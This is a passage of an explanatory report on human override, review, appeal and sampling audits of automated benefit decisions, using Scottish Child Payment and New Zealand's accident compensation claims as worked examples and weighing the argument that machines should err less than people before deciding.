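# Human Override and Verification in Automated Decisions, and the Demand That Machines Err Less Than People

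## What it means for an automated decision to be overridable

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case that a machine makes, or shapes so heavily that no person really decides it. Public bodies and companies now automate decisions about welfare benefits, credit, bail, medical care and dismissal. The machine may be a large statistical model or a short list of fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both as automated decision-making. The person affected will rarely know which kind of machine produced the decision.

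An automated decision is overridable if someone with the authority can replace the machine's answer with a different one. In practice, a lot depends on who that person is, when they can act, and whether anybody has to ask them first.

### One claim, from application to tribunal

Scottish Child Payment is a benefit for low-income families, worth £27.15 a week since April 2025. Applicants must live in Scotland, and they or their partner must be the main person looking after a child under 16. They or their partner must also already receive one of several other benefits, such as Universal Credit. Suppose a father in Glasgow applies online, as about nine in ten applicants do.

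Social Security Scotland automates only decisions that favour the claimant, according to *Automated decision making*, a page on the Scottish government's site mygov.scot. A computer checks a claimant's application against the award criteria. If the claimant meets them, the computer makes the award and no official looks at the claim. Otherwise, it passes the claim to a case worker, who assesses it by hand. This report calls the design grant-only automation.

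The earliest chance for a person to act comes before the system has made a decision. EDPS recommends handing welfare claims to a person at this stage when, for instance, income records conflict with the income a claimant has declared, or a family is in hardship that no document shows. It also warns that a system can register high uncertainty about a case and still process it, unless its designers have built in an explicit way to pass the case on.

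An official can also change a machine's decision before it takes effect, when nobody has yet been paid or refused. The EDPS considers this the stage where oversight can matter most, because the official can still prevent the harm. The Scottish scheme, as mygov.scot describes it, has no such stage for automatic awards.

Suppose the father's claim goes to a case worker, who turns it down. He can ask for a re-determination, in which the agency decides the claim again. He has 31 days to ask, or up to a year with a good reason for the delay, and the agency then has 16 working days to answer. The people who decide the second time will not have worked on the original decision, according to One Parent Families Scotland's *Challenging a decision from Social Security Scotland*. If the answer is still no, or if the agency misses its deadline, he can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal is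 independent of the agency and looks at the claim again, according to *How to challenge a Social Security Scotland decision* (2026), a guide by the charity Child Poverty Action Group.

Finally, people can act on the system as a whole by rewriting the criteria the computer applies, commissioning an audit, or checking a sample of finished decisions. Sampling takes less work than checking everything, but EDPS points out that it happens after the decision, so the family may already have gone without the money by the time a reviewer finds the error. Errors in cases outside the sample remain uncorrected. Rewriting the criteria helps later applicants more than it helps the father in Glasgow.

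### Override, review, appeal, verification, shutdown

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes trouble later, when it comes to asking whether any of them works.

An override occurs when a person replaces the machine's decision or recommendation with a different one. Human review is broader and covers any case in which a person with the power to change the decision examines it, before or after it takes effect. Most reviews presumably end in agreement, so a low number of overrides is hard to interpret from outside. The machine could be nearly always right, or the reviewers could have stopped checking its decisions carefully. An appeal is a review that the affected person requests, usually heard by someone who had no part in the original decision.

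Verification means checking the machine's output against evidence other than the output itself. An official can verify a wage figure by phoning the employer, but finding the machine's stated reasons plausible does not verify it. Verification does not itself change a decision, but it can give a reviewer grounds to change it.

Being able to shut a system down is different from being able to override its decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference precise using the oracle machine from computability theory, an algorithm that can pause, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the outside source is a person, and a question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. If the algorithm asks no real questions, it computes the same function of its inputs whoever is supervising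 it, and the person can only let it run or halt it. The paper calls this "trivial monitoring". If the algorithm asks one real question at the very end and adopts the answer as its output, the person makes the final decision. If it asks real questions repeatedly, the person and the machine work out the result together. For example, a route planner might give a driver one route to accept or reject, a choice among several routes, or a say in the planning from the start.

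On this model, an override requires that the person be asked at least one real question. An official who can only halt the computer leaves the father in Glasgow with no decision, which for a family short of money is not much better than a refusal. Still, as Chiodo and colleagues also note, the power to stop has the advantage that a person only has to recognise that something has gone wrong, whereas correcting a decision requires being able to do the machine's task.

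A human is "in the loop" when they take an active part in the system's operation, and "on the loop" when they supervise it and intervene only if necessary. A case worker is in the loop for every Scottish Child Payment claim except automatic awards, which have nobody in the loop.

### Decision support, and when it stops being support

In decision support, a machine provides a score or recommendation, and a person makes the decision. In principle, this is clearly distinct from an automated decision, which no person makes.

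A person can formally approve every decision without really making any of them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a credit score that SCHUFA, a German company, supplied to banks. A bank employee formally granted or refused each loan, but according to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, the employees systematically relied on the score and never contested it. The court treated the score itself as the automated decision. Similarly, the UK statute on police use of personal data, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

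Organisations have an interest in where the line falls between automating a step and automating a decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has stressed that it automates processing steps and makes no automated decisions, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. That may accurately describe who holds the legal power, but only looking at what officials do with the results can show whether much remains to be decided once the steps have run.

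Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. A reviewer with this bias approves the machine's wrong decisions along with its right ones, so the review corrects little. The EDPS therefore suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it were deciding alone and supervise it accordingly.

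### What "by default" adds

A safeguard by default, such as the Scottish handover to a case worker, operates in every case without the affected person having to ask for it. The father doesn't need to know that a computer checked his claim and failed to find him eligible. Re-determination is a right on request, so he has to read the letter, suspect that it is mistaken, find out what he can do about it and act within the time limit.

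Social Security Scotland's *Scottish Child Payment statistics to 30 September 2025* (2025) give some idea of how often claimants challenge decisions and succeed. Between April and September 2025 the agency processed 19,205 applications and denied 27% of them, or roughly 5,200. That count leaves out refusals the agency had since reversed, so first refusals were somewhat more common. In the same period it received 1,165 requests for re-determination, about one for every five first refusals. Some of those requests will have concerned the amount of an award, so the share of refused applicants who asked was probably lower. The agency decided 1,060 requests and found for the claimant in 585 of them, or 55%. Appeals were much rarer. Claimants had made 305 since the benefit opened to applications in November 2020, and 55 of the 190 completed appeals had succeeded.

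The people who stayed silent would not necessarily have won 55% of the time, because someone with a strong case, or with a missing document now in hand, has more reason to ask for a review. But more than 4,000 refused applicants did not ask. If even one in ten of them had a good claim, several hundred families lost money in half a year because they had to request a review to be protected.

Defaults can determine whether someone receives a payment, as well as whether a decision is reviewed. Families who already receive Scottish Child Payment get two related grants without applying, one for early learning and one for starting school, if they meet the criteria and have not opted out.

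The model for this way of thinking is data protection by design and by default, which Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires. "By design" means that an organisation builds data protection into a system while planning it. "By default" means that, if the user changes nothing, the system processes only the personal data that each purpose needs. Applied to decisions about people, this means that someone who never complains still gets the check. The EDPS similarly argues that systems for allocating welfare or pricing credit should respect fundamental rights by design, instead of leaving reviewers to repair violations afterwards.

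British law has moved the other way. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes recent amendments as a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). A right of challenge is worth having, but it only helps if someone exercises it.

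### Two kinds of error

An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong. For a benefit, a wrong decision can be a wrongful refusal, where an eligible person gets nothing, or a wrongful grant, where an ineligible person gets paid. Technical writers call these errors false positives or false negatives, depending on what the machine is checking for. A wrongful refusal is a false negative in an eligibility check, while an honest claimant flagged in a fraud check is a false positive.

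Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants hurt different people, but a single error rate counts them together. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, 700 come from eligible families and 300 from ineligible ones, and a machine decides 50 wrongly, an error rate of 5%. If all 50 errors are wrongful refusals, one eligible family in 14 goes without the money. If all 50 are wrongful grants, every eligible family gets paid, and public money also goes to 50 ineligible families.

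An overall accuracy rate can also conceal which claimants the errors affect. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claimants have irregular earnings and that 40 of the 50 errors fall on them. Their error rate is 40%, while the rate for the other 900 is about 1%. The agency could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but that figure would mislead a claimant with irregular earnings. Errors can be uneven in real systems too. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, overestimated the risk for some defendants along ethnic lines, as Barot recounts. Checking a sample of decisions may also miss such a pattern if the sample contains too few people from the group with the higher error rate.

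All of this assumes that somebody can establish what the right decision was. That is usually possible for a benefit with written conditions, but much harder for bail, where the decision rests on a forecast.

### Two claims that can pull apart

The two claims to test are that people should be able to overturn machine decisions, and that a machine should decide only if it errs less often than competent human decision-makers. The second claim is called the better-than-human standard, and the reason for it is that the people being judged would otherwise suffer extra mistakes because of the automation.

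The two claims can conflict, though many people who distrust automated decisions would accept both. Suppose a machine meets the standard because it gets 5 cases in 100 wrong, while the official who reviews its work would get 10 wrong. If the official decides every case afresh and always overrides the machine when they disagree, the final error rate is 10 in 100, twice the machine's. In a passage that EDPS quotes, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out in 1983 that designers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor it.

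Reviewers also can't be relied on to recognize when a machine's decision is better than their own. Barot describes forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts over the algorithm's, even though the human forecasts had up to twice the error rate. This is the opposite of automation bias, which lets bad decisions through, and it can lead reviewers to override good ones.

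This does not make people the weaker party in every system. In the Scottish scheme, the computer only grants claims, so case workers made the refusals that the agency reversed (though some of the reversals may have rested on new evidence). A reviewer who errs more often than the machine overall may still do better on particular claims. The father in Glasgow, for example, may have a letter that settles who looks after his child but isn't in any database. An official who has read it has private information, a relevant fact that the machine lacks, so the machine's better average is a poor reason to prefer its answer on that claim.

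## How human control and verification are built into a decision process

The letter about who looks after the Glasgow father's child can help him only if an official reads it. That depends on choices the agency's designers made before he applied, starting with which decisions the machine may make.

### A machine that can accept but not decline

New Zealand runs grant-only automation on a much larger scale than Scotland does. Since 1974 the country has covered people for accidental injuries regardless of fault. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs the scheme, handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Until 2018 its staff processed every claim by hand.

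Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, describe the new system as a series of three checkpoints. The system first checks that the form is complete, including the date and place of the accident, the type of injury and the claimant's residency status. It then searches the form for words that place the accident in a known category, such as a fall or a rugby injury. Finally, two statistical models score the claim. Any claim that doesn't get through goes to a member of staff. The system cannot decline a claim, and Zerilli and colleagues admire this as a way of turning a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one.

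The technical summary from ACC (2018) differs on the second checkpoint. It describes the accident categories as used for injury prevention and statistics, not for approval. If the system can't fill them in, a staff member does, and the cover decision goes ahead regardless. However, certain key terms on the form do lower a claim's score.

The first model is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that ACC's staff would accept the claim. It adds up a weight for each feature of the claim to get a total, s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), which approaches 1 as s grows. The diagnosis counts for far more than everything else combined. The other features include the delay in claiming, the claimant's age and the past acceptance rate of the clinic that sent the form. ACC left out gender and ethnicity. It also rejected more complex models that tend to be slightly more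 accurate, because people find it very hard to work out how those models reach a score.

The system accepts a claim if the probability is above a threshold that ACC sets. If the probability is just below the threshold, a second model predicts the claim's cost, and the system accepts the claim if that cost is low. A claim well below the threshold goes to a person regardless of its likely cost. When a form lists several diagnoses, one doubtful diagnosis sends the whole claim to staff, so a claim for a sprained ankle has to wait if the same form mentions alcohol poisoning.

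The second model doesn't measure whether a claim is a good one. ACC has decided that some slightly doubtful claims are cheaper to pay than to check, which seems sensible for minor injuries. But grant-only automation does lead to some wrongful grants, which levy payers and taxpayers fund. People may also learn which claims get through. Finity's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025) reports a suspicion, without clear evidence, that some doctors stretch the limits of eligibility to get their patients treated faster. They could do that under manual processing too, but they have less reason to hold back if nobody reads most claims.

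The system still influences refusals under this design. Suppose that it accepts 90% of claims and ACC accepts 97% overall, which is close to ACC's published figures. Staff then decline about 30% of the claims that reach them, compared with 3% of all claims. An official who opens a claim that the system has held back may well take the hold as a hint that something is wrong with it. The claimant also waits longer, and if the system holds back one group's claims more often, that group waits longer on average. ACC tested both models for differences by gender and ethnicity before launch and reported only minor ones.

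### The New Zealand scheme today

ACC seems to have kept the basic design. In a later reply to an information request, it again described a model that can accept a claim or label it "held", but can't decline one. The system approves 92% of general cover claims, according to ACC's *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*. Some kinds of claim routinely go to staff, including accidental deaths, hearing loss and serious injuries, according to ACC's *How we assess claims*. The main gain is speed. Claimants used to wait weeks for a letter, but a patient can now get a text message within seconds of the doctor submitting the form, an ACC representative told eHealthNews.nz.

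But the protection covers only the decision to let someone into the scheme. Whether an injured person keeps receiving compensation is a separate decision, and ACC has been trying to end compensation for more long-term claimants. RNZ (2025) reported that ACC removed a record 8,000 as "work ready" in the year to June 2025 and aimed to remove 11,675 the following year. ACC now uses AI models to scan long-term claims and flag some for staff to look at, according to Insurance Business' *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use*. ACC says it does this to make sure those clients are getting the right support. A flag doesn't end anyone's payments, but it helps determine whose payments an official examines. A claimant who hears that ACC's system "won't decline any claims" could easily miss the distinction between accepting a claim and continuing to pay it.

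### Sending uncertain cases to a person

ACC's threshold is an example of deferral, in which a machine decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The designers have to set how confident the machine must be to decide a case. ACC tried several thresholds when it tested its first model on a tenth of the claims from the second half of 2016, whose outcomes it already knew.

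| Share of diagnoses accepted automatically | Number accepted | Number ACC later declined |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12,840 | 2 |
| 50% | 64,199 | 60 |
| 80% | 102,718 | 218 |
| 90% | 115,558 | 409 |

Accuracy falls only slightly, from 99.98% in the top row to 99.65% in the bottom row, but this average is a poor guide to where to set the threshold. Going from 80% to 90% added 12,840 diagnoses, of which ACC later declined 191, or 1.5%. It declined two of the 12,840 safest diagnoses. Staff would have had to read about 67 of the added diagnoses to find one that ACC later declined. Even then, they would often have had no grounds to object, because most of the later declines followed from information that arrived after registration.

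At two million claims a year, the same step moves about 200,000 of them from staff to the machine. If reading a claim takes 20 minutes, which is an illustrative guess, reading those claims would take about 42 full-time staff.

A fixed threshold on the machine's confidence ignores how good the reviewer is. Machine-learning researchers have developed a method called learning to defer that also accounts for the reviewer's accuracy. In a simple version, developers collect past cases with the machine's answer, a reviewer's answer and the correct answer. They use these to estimate, for a case with features x, the probability m(x) that the machine is wrong and the probability h(x) that the reviewer is wrong. They also set c, the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. The system passes a case to the reviewer if m(x) > h(x) + c. Otherwise the machine decides.

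Suppose that c is 1% and that the machine has an 8% chance of error on each of two claims, one that depends on childcare arrangements and one that depends on a self-employed parent's accounts. Reviewers get childcare claims wrong 3% of the time. Adding c gives 4%, which is less than 8%, so the first claim goes to a reviewer. Reviewers misread accounts 12% of the time, so the machine decides the second claim. A fixed threshold on the machine's chance of error would send either both claims to a reviewer or neither.

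The method needs more data than a threshold does. Somebody has to establish the correct answers, and reviewers have to spend time on cases that the machine will later decide on its own. The estimates also go out of date. For example, a reviewer who got 3% of files wrong with an hour for each may get many more wrong with ten minutes.

Both methods have a more serious weakness, because a machine can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Its confidence is an estimate based on the cases it learned from, and may be far off for a case that differs in a way its data does not capture. ACC found examples when its experts examined claims that the model would have accepted but staff had declined. The model was wrong about only a few of them, and most of those lacked the external force that the law requires for an accident. ACC responded by adding words like "yawn" to the model's key terms. Before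 that, a claim for an injury caused by yawning could score well because the diagnosis was ordinary, and its score would not have prompted anyone to check it.

Designers can guard against some of this with rules that apply regardless of the machine's confidence. If ACC has seen a diagnosis fewer than 30 times, or accepted it fewer than 20 times, it sets the weight for that diagnosis to −1,234.5, which makes the probability of acceptance practically zero and sends the claim to a person. This works well for rare diagnoses, but it would not have helped with the yawning claims, where the diagnosis was familiar and only the cause was unusual.

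ACC's model learned from 12 million past claims, and its score estimates whether a member of staff would accept a new claim. If staff had been wrongly declining claims for some kind of injury for years, those claims would get low scores and go to staff, who might well decline them again.

What the machine does with the person's answer also matters. In the 2025 classification by Chiodo and colleagues, a held claim is a set-up where the person answers one real question at the end, because the official's answer becomes the decision. If officials could correct a wrong diagnosis code and have the model score the claim again, the process would be closer to producing the result jointly. ACC's system, as it stood in 2018, scored each claim only once.

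### Delaying the effect of an adverse decision

An agency can let grants take effect immediately but hold refusals, cuts and penalties until someone has checked them. The wait protects people who already receive a benefit as long as their payments continue. Suppose a machine proposed stopping Scottish Child Payment for 1,000 children, and officials took two weeks to check. At £27.15 a week for each child, continuing the payments would cost £54,300. If a fifth of the proposals were mistaken, a fifth of that money would go to families who were entitled to it. Without the delay, those families would lose their payments until they noticed and got the decision reversed.

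But delay hurts a new applicant. The father in Glasgow receives nothing while an official checks whether to refuse him, so a slow check hurts him almost as much as a refusal. A deadline helps, particularly if the agency bears the consequences of missing it. ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy* gives ACC 21 days to decide an ordinary claim and two months to decide a complicated one. ACC can extend these limits to at most four and nine months, respectively, but only if it lacks the information to decide. If ACC misses the deadline, the claim counts as approved. By contrast, when Social Security Scotland misses its deadline for a re-determination, the claimant gains the right to appeal, which means more waiting.

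Human review has to take place before an automated decision causes harm. The EDPS gives the example of a police system that selects people to arrest and search. If a person reviews the case only after the arrest, officers may release a wrongly identified suspect, but the suspect has already been arrested. In emergencies there may be no time to wait for a review, so another safeguard is needed.

### What a reviewer needs

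Passing a case to a person achieves little if that person can't realistically disagree with the machine. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or unsafe. Two of them are that the machine will run only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand over unusual cases. Three others are that the reviewer will know what to do, be able to do it, and want to protect the people affected.

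The other seven assumptions are about how people and machines work together. Organisations assume that a machine's output doesn't influence human judgment, that a decision stops being automated once somebody supervises it, and that reviewers have both the authority to disagree and the controls to act on it. They also expect people and machines to do better in combination, explanations to improve oversight, and a reviewer to make up for a defective system. EDPS illustrates these assumptions mostly with cases in which oversight failed. The cases are good evidence that each assumption can be false, but we can infer little from them about how often it is. Experiments on whether explanations improve oversight, for example, have had mixed results.

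Following a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS sets four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the job. Meeting these conditions costs money, mostly because it takes time.

A reviewer who has only the data the machine used can catch a mistake in how the machine processed it, but not a mistake in the data itself. To verify the father's claim, an official needs to be able to read his letter, phone a school or ask for another document. ACC's staff sometimes have to get a specialist's opinion on whether an injury came from an accident or from wear and tear. Such checks can add days or weeks to a case, so an agency that wants decisions the same afternoon will probably get few of them.

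Reducing the time spent on each case is also the easiest way for an agency to economise without changing the documented design. An agency that reviews 200,000 claims a year needs about 42 staff if each review takes 20 minutes, but only about four if each takes two minutes. In either case, it could truthfully report that a person reviews every doubtful claim.

Reviewers' skill is harder to maintain, because it fades without practice. Zerilli and colleagues draw on decades of research into pilots and control-room operators, who lose their manual skills when a machine does the work. They also quote Lisanne Bainbridge's point that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. This seems the best argument in the research they cite for deferring cases to a person rather than having someone monitor the system. An official who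 decides held claims all day gets practice that watching a stream of nearly always correct decisions doesn't provide. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's past failures during training. Some organisations also insert deliberate errors to keep reviewers alert.

Giving people the authority to override decisions requires little extra staffing, but managers can take that authority away without changing any rule. The EDPS reports that advisers at public job centres in Poland had formal authority to override the algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using it.

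One way to keep reviewers independent is to have them record their own answer before they see the machine's, which the EDPS suggests for decisions that aren't urgent. But the reviewer then has to work through every case in full, so the machine saves hardly any staff time. This comes close to telling people not to use the algorithm, as Zerilli and colleagues remark about a similar proposal for judges. It may still be worthwhile for a few grave decisions, or for a random fraction of routine ones.

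### Appeals and the record of overrides

If the reviewer is also wrong, the next safeguard is an appeal to someone new. The new person can either read the first decision and then confirm or reject it, or decide the case without knowing what the first person concluded. EDPS draws this distinction when it discusses having two people check a decision. Reading the first decision takes less time but makes the second person more likely to agree with it. Deciding independently roughly doubles the work.

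Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily double the care taken over a decision. Research that Zerilli and colleagues cite finds that people put in less effort when they share a task with others. Two reviewers who each count on the other may catch fewer errors than their employer expects. This is probably less of a problem in an appeal, because the first official has finished and the claimant has given the second one a reason to check the decision.

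To challenge a decision, a claimant needs to know what to dispute. The European Data Protection Supervisor wants organisations to explain a decision well enough for the person to understand and challenge it. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation lets claimants see the score for their injury, which is more than most agencies do, but a claimant couldn't tell from a low score alone which document might settle the matter.

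Agencies should also keep a log of what the machine proposed, what the reviewer decided and why. If reviewers have to write a reason only when they disagree, they have an incentive to agree because it is quicker. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements as well would reduce that incentive, but add a few minutes to each sampled case.

A log of overrides is not enough to judge how good reviewers are, because it leaves out the errors they missed. Suppose reviewers override 30 of 1,000 decisions, and 20 of those overrides are correct. To find their catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong decisions that they override, a manager also needs to estimate how many wrong decisions they let through, which means checking a sample of the other 970. If the sample suggests that 2% of those are wrong, the reviewers caught 20 errors and missed about 19, a catch rate of about half.

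### What a sample of decisions can verify

If an auditor checks n randomly chosen decisions and the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 1% and 300 decisions, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A machine that erred in 1% of cases or more would therefore produce an error-free sample less than one time in 20, so 300 correct decisions support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The smallest error-free sample that supports this conclusion is 299 decisions.

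A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. By this rule, rare errors are hard to rule out because an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases to check, all correct | Time for one auditor, at an hour per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | under two weeks |
| 1% | 299 | eight weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | almost two years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | almost 19 years |

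An auditor who plans to tolerate one error in the sample needs 473 cases to support the same 1% claim. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 error-free cases are enough for 20,000 decisions or for two million. But 1% of two million is 20,000 wrong decisions, and an agency might reasonably want a much lower limit.

The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every error. Auditors who only reread the file that the machine used may miss half of the errors, and then finding no errors in 300 cases supports an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate, not 1%. Phoning employers and doctors would lower that limit again, but would take more than an hour per case.

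A random sample may also include too few people from a small group to verify the decisions about them. If 2% of claimants have irregular earnings, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Six correct decisions out of six are compatible with an error rate of 39% in that group, because a machine with that error rate would still get all six right one time in 20. To support a rate below 1% for these claimants, the auditor needs 299 of their cases, all decided correctly. Finding that many by sampling all claimants would take about 15,000 cases, so sampling the group separately is far less work. That requires knowing who belongs to the group, and an agency may not know this if, for example, the group is an ethnic one and the agency doesn't record ethnicity.

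EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the machine's confidence is low. ACC did something similar after launch. According to ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check*, when the system accepts a claim that scored just above the threshold, it also creates a task for a staff member to verify the decision. ACC expected to drop the check once it had confidence in the threshold. Checking borderline cases is a good way to find out whether the threshold is too low, but it misses wrong decisions that scored far above it, so some of the sample has to come from cases that look safe. An auditor who combines the two groups also has to weight the results, because errors among borderline cases would otherwise make the system look worse than it is.

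Before launch, ACC used an even more efficient method, sampling only claims that the model would have accepted but staff had ultimately declined. Its expert excluded 200 of the 329 sampled claims from the test, for example because a form lacked a signature and other rules would have stopped the claim first. Of the remaining 129, the expert found that the model had been wrong about 119 and that staff had wrongly declined the other 10.

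Cases where the model and staff disagree are a good place to look for errors, but finding them requires a person to decide the case too. That no longer happens once the machine accepts claims alone. Comparing decisions also can't reveal a wrongful grant that both the model and the staff would have made.

### Deciding in advance when to suspend the system

A machine that passed its tests can get worse as the world changes. For example, doctors may start using new diagnosis codes, or a new law may change who qualifies. Statisticians call this concept drift. ACC planned to watch for it by tracking changes in the scores and in the data behind them. This takes less work than reviewing cases, but someone still has to decide how bad the results must get before the machine stops making decisions.

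It is better to set that point beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad month. Suppose an agency accepts an error rate of 1% and audits 300 randomly chosen decisions each month. It should expect about three errors per audit. At that rate, only about one audit in 85 will find eight or more errors, so eight is a reasonable trigger. If the rate has risen to 4%, the audit will reach the trigger about nine times in ten. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but produce more false alarms. The agency should also name a person who can suspend the system without asking the manager whose targets depend on it.

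Suspension is only useful if people can take over. If ACC's system stopped accepting claims, staff would have to decide about 1.8 million a year, which at 20 minutes each would take 375 people. ACC could not delay the claims for long, because a backlog is not a permitted ground for extending the deadline, and any claims it failed to decide in time would count as approved. In Scotland, a missed deadline does not produce an award, so the families would have to wait. An agency that wants to be able to suspend its system has to keep enough trained staff to run without it for a while, or at least to handle the most urgent cases, and pay them even while the system is working.

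## The argument that a machine should err less than a person before it decides

An agency that keeps trained staff in reserve still has to decide whether the machine should have taken over their work at all. Zerilli and colleagues, who praised New Zealand's accident scheme in 2019, argue that a machine should not make decisions in high-stakes or safety-critical work unless it is significantly better at the task than a proficient human expert. They worry mainly that the people who are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes will stop catching them.

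### Why people supervise good machines badly

The argument starts with the person who used to do a task and now has to watch a machine do it. Zerilli and colleagues list four difficulties with this change. The capacity problem is that the machine may work faster, or use more information, than any person can follow. In high-frequency trading, for example, many more trades will have gone through before anyone diagnoses a fault. The attitudinal problem is that someone who has watched a system work well for months comes to assume that it always will. The attentional problem is that the person's attention drifts, and the currency problem is that their skills fade.

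Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on the attitude of the people supervising the machine. The research they draw on, mostly about aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, finds that complacency affects experts as much as novices and largely resists training. People watch a machine closely if it often fails but grow complacent if it rarely does, especially when other work competes for their attention.

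If that is right, improving a machine can make the results worse. The figures below are invented, and they leave out correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

| Machine's errors per 1,000 decisions | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 20 |
| 50 | 60% | 30 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

The machine that makes 50 errors is much more accurate than the one that makes 200, but more of its errors reach the public because the reviewer has stopped looking carefully. The machine that makes one error is safe even if the reviewer catches nothing. This is why Zerilli and colleagues think the danger is greatest when a machine is usually right but not always.

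However, the danger peaks in the middle only if vigilance falls faster than the error rate does. If the reviewer missed 30% of the 50 errors instead of 60%, only 15 would get through, and the better machine would be an improvement. Studies of cockpits and control rooms give good reason to think that vigilance falls as machines improve, but they don't show how steeply it would fall in a benefits office.

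Much of this thinking goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates everything he can and leaves them the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then get less practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running. Bainbridge noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has no time for that. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

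Bainbridge argues that if an organisation brought in a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the person checking it has no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept. She calls the checker's job "an impossible task".

How far the point applies depends on why the organisation bought the machine. Bainbridge assumes that the machine does the job better than the operator. A more recent restatement of her argument, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), says that it does the job more reliably "or cheaper". An agency that automates to save on salaries may get a machine that does the job worse than its staff, who can then check it if they have the time.

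Some of her other points also apply less well outside the control room. A plant operator may have seconds to react, while a case worker can set a file aside until the claimant phones back. The problem of complacency carries over more easily, because it requires only a machine that is usually right and a person with many other tasks.

### The options Zerilli and colleagues leave open

Zerilli and colleagues don't think anyone can remove the tendency to complacency, so they look for ways around it. An agency can wait until the machine is nearly perfect, automate only part of the task, or use a machine so obviously imperfect that people stay alert.

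Their example of a divided task is border control, where automatic gates check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs do the rest. Dividing the task isn't enough on its own. Officers can neglect a gate that usually works as easily as a fully automated border, so each automated part has to meet the standard separately. Division helps because a nearly perfect machine is more likely to exist for a narrow task. Their model of a good division is New Zealand's grant-only scheme.

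Zerilli and colleagues defend deliberately choosing an obviously imperfect machine when it has information or methods that people lack, such as a tool that searches large databases for patterns in reoffending. A judge using such a tool still has to reach her own answer and treats the tool as a second opinion. They worry that as these tools improve, tired judges will start to follow them without anyone having decided that judges should.

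Bainbridge's paper objects to two of these options. She thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. These objections apply most directly to inserting deliberate errors, which Zerilli and colleagues consider promising, but an obviously imperfect tool could easily cause the same problems.

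She was also unimpressed by the idea of giving people and machines the tasks each does best. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because the person loses practice and a sense of how the work is going. Zerilli and colleagues partly answer this objection by suggesting that people and machines pass a task back and forth when they are about equally good at it. The New Zealand scheme has no such exchange, and Zerilli and colleagues don't think it needs one.

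### Beating people is not the same as being nearly perfect

The recommendation is unclear about how reliable the machine must be. Zerilli and colleagues write of "near perfect (better-than-human)" reliability, as if the two meant the same thing. Both descriptions are true of some machines, such as an automatic gearbox, which changes gear at least as well as most drivers do and hardly ever fails.

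Zerilli and colleagues give different examples for machines that make judgments. One program predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings correctly, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. Another detects early Alzheimer's disease with a little over 80% accuracy up to a decade before the first symptoms, which no pathologist can match. They describe software of this kind as approaching the better-than-human standard. They add that if it pulls any further ahead of people, following it without thinking presumably won't matter much, though the Supreme Court program is far from perfect, since it gets one ruling in four wrong.

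Their view has some merit, because if the experts would have been wrong more often than the program, an expert who blindly follows it does better on average than one who ignores it. But the averages don't show how many of the program's mistakes the expert would have got right, which could be all of them or none. If the expert was right about many of them, and could tell which ones, then an attentive expert would improve on the program, and complacency would lead to avoidable mistakes.

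The phrase "better than human" therefore covers at least three standards, and a machine can pass one while failing another.

The easiest standard to meet is a lower average error rate than competent people have. The Supreme Court program meets it. Meeting this standard is a good reason to prefer a machine's answer to a person's unaided answer, as long as all mistakes are about equally serious, but it doesn't show that people can safely stop checking the machine's answers.

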